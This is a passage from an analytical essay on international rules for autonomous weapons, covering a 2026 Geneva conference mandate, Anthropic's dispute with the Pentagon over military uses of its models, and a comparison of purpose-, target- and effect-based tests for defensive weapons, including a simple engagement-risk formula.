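The report went to a Review Conference of the convention's members, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an international instrument, and that states will decide only after that whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough.

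According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority early in the week supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on Saturday, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". An hour and a half later, the phrase had been removed and "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate". Løvold plainly wants a treaty and blames both countries, but this account of the wording agrees with the mandate that Jurist reports.

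For defensive weapons, the most important omission is an agreed mandate to prohibit anything. States have not settled whether any systems will be banned, let alone whether a ban would cover a border turret or an unpredictable battery. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both views can be right, since the group now has something to draft, but any member can still prevent it from becoming law.

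### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to restrict how their products are used. In early 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove necessary.

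Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, said he had presented Anthropic with cases he considered low-risk, in which an automatic system would stop drones attacking a base or an incoming missile that left people too little time to respond. By his account, Anthropic offered to make an exception for such cases. He objected to working by exception because he could not foresee every use the armed forces would need in the years to come and did not want to go back to a supplier for each one. Anthropic said it had been willing to allow missile defence, so the two sides seem to have agreed more about missile defence than about who should decide on later uses. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court in March 2026.

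Michael's objection has some force, since a commander facing a new kind of incoming attack cannot wait for a lawyer to interpret a contract. But the Pentagon's own directive also works by exception. It requires senior review of autonomous weapons except for the kinds it lists, and Michael holds one of the offices that carry out the review. The difference is that the Pentagon controls these exceptions and can amend the list, or waive the review in an emergency, without asking anyone outside.

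Anthropic's offer can be criticised for a different reason. Anthropic said it refused because the models were not reliable enough, but using them for defence doesn't make them more reliable. An exception for defence therefore has to be justified some other way, such as by the little harm done by mistakenly shooting at an empty drone or the great harm done by letting a real missile through, and neither justification applies to every defensive use.

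Whether an engagement is "low-risk" also depends on details that a hypothetical case leaves out. An interceptor that destroys a missile in space, far from any other traffic, is about as safe as an automatic weapon can be, provided the system has correctly identified it as a missile. "Drone defence" could mean protecting a base at the edge of a desert or one beside a civil airport, and a sensible supplier or commander would treat the two differently.

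### Purpose, target and effect

The rules described so far use three kinds of test. The American exemption depends mainly on the weapon's purpose, a ban on anti-personnel weapons depends on the target, and the December draft's prohibition, like one of the two the ICRC wants, depends on whether people can foresee the effects. The following cases show how much the results of these tests can differ. The first column of results assumes an American weapon that an operator can stop in time.

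| Weapon and use | Could it skip American senior review? | Is it outside a ban on anti-personnel weapons? | Can its users foresee and limit the effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles in an empty sea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic battery beside a busy air route | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Gun that protects an uncrewed vehicle in enemy territory | Yes, since 2023 | Yes, if it fires only at equipment | Depends on who is nearby |
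| Base interceptor that revises its own target profile | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Radar hunter over a patch of sea that aircraft have just checked | No | Yes | Largely |
| Border turret that fires at people by itself | No | No | Doubtful |

The tests give the same result for the ship's gun and roughly the same result for the turret, but different results for everything in between. The battery passes the first two tests and may fail the third, whereas the radar hunter fails the first and largely passes the third.

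A test based on a weapon's purpose is easy to apply, because officials need only know what the weapon is for and can decide before anybody builds it. This helps a department that buys hundreds of systems and has a limited number of senior people to review them. The test sorts weapons well as long as the defensive ones really are supervised, local and pointed at an empty sky. Those reasons for trusting the "defensive" label no longer apply when it also covers a robot's cannon or a battery linked to radars a hundred kilometres away. The test is also of little use between rivals, who will each call their own weapons defensive.

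If a rule limits what a weapon may target, engineers can build part of that limit into the weapon. A gun that fires only at objects moving faster than 200 metres a second will not fire at a person on foot, and a foreign inspector who was allowed to see the settings could confirm the limit. This makes a ban on anti-personnel weapons perhaps the most practical of the proposals. But it would not have protected the passengers of an airliner, and armies that agreed to target only vehicles could still kill everyone in them.

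The third test comes closest to the danger that matters, but it is the hardest to apply in advance. Whether people can anticipate a battery's effects depends on the traffic at the time, the settings, and what the commander has been told, so no official can settle the question when the army buys the battery. A state accused of breaking the rule could also keep its settings and logs secret and insist that it had foreseen everything it needed to. The draft qualifies the prohibition with the words "as required by" the law of war, so the prohibition arguably adds nothing to states' existing duties.

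It becomes more useful when people turn it into limits they can check, as the draft's measures on time, area and number of engagements would. Suppose a commander wants the chance of even one false engagement to stay below *r*, and each harmless aircraft has an independent chance *f* of setting off the weapon. The number of harmless aircraft that may pass while it is in automatic mode is then at most:

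log(1 − *r*) / log(1 − *f*)

If *f* is one in a thousand and the commander will accept a risk of 1%, the weapon can stay on automatic fire while ten aircraft pass. That allows half an hour beside an air route with twenty aircraft an hour, and twenty hours where one aircraft passes every two hours. The figures are invented, and real errors would cluster, so a careful commander would want a margin. But the same standard sets a short limit in one place and a long one in another without anybody having to decide whether the weapon is defensive.

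Such a limit needs an honest estimate of *f*. The weapon's owner is best placed to make that estimate but has an interest in making it low. The limit also has to allow exceptions when missiles are incoming, because switching the weapon off after half an hour may cause more deaths than it prevents. A government could let a commander exceed the limit during an attack and require a record of when, why and for how long. The December draft already asked states to have internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations of the law. Investigators could use those records to check whether the commander's estimate of the traffic was reasonable, which they could not do from the word "defensive" in a purchasing file.
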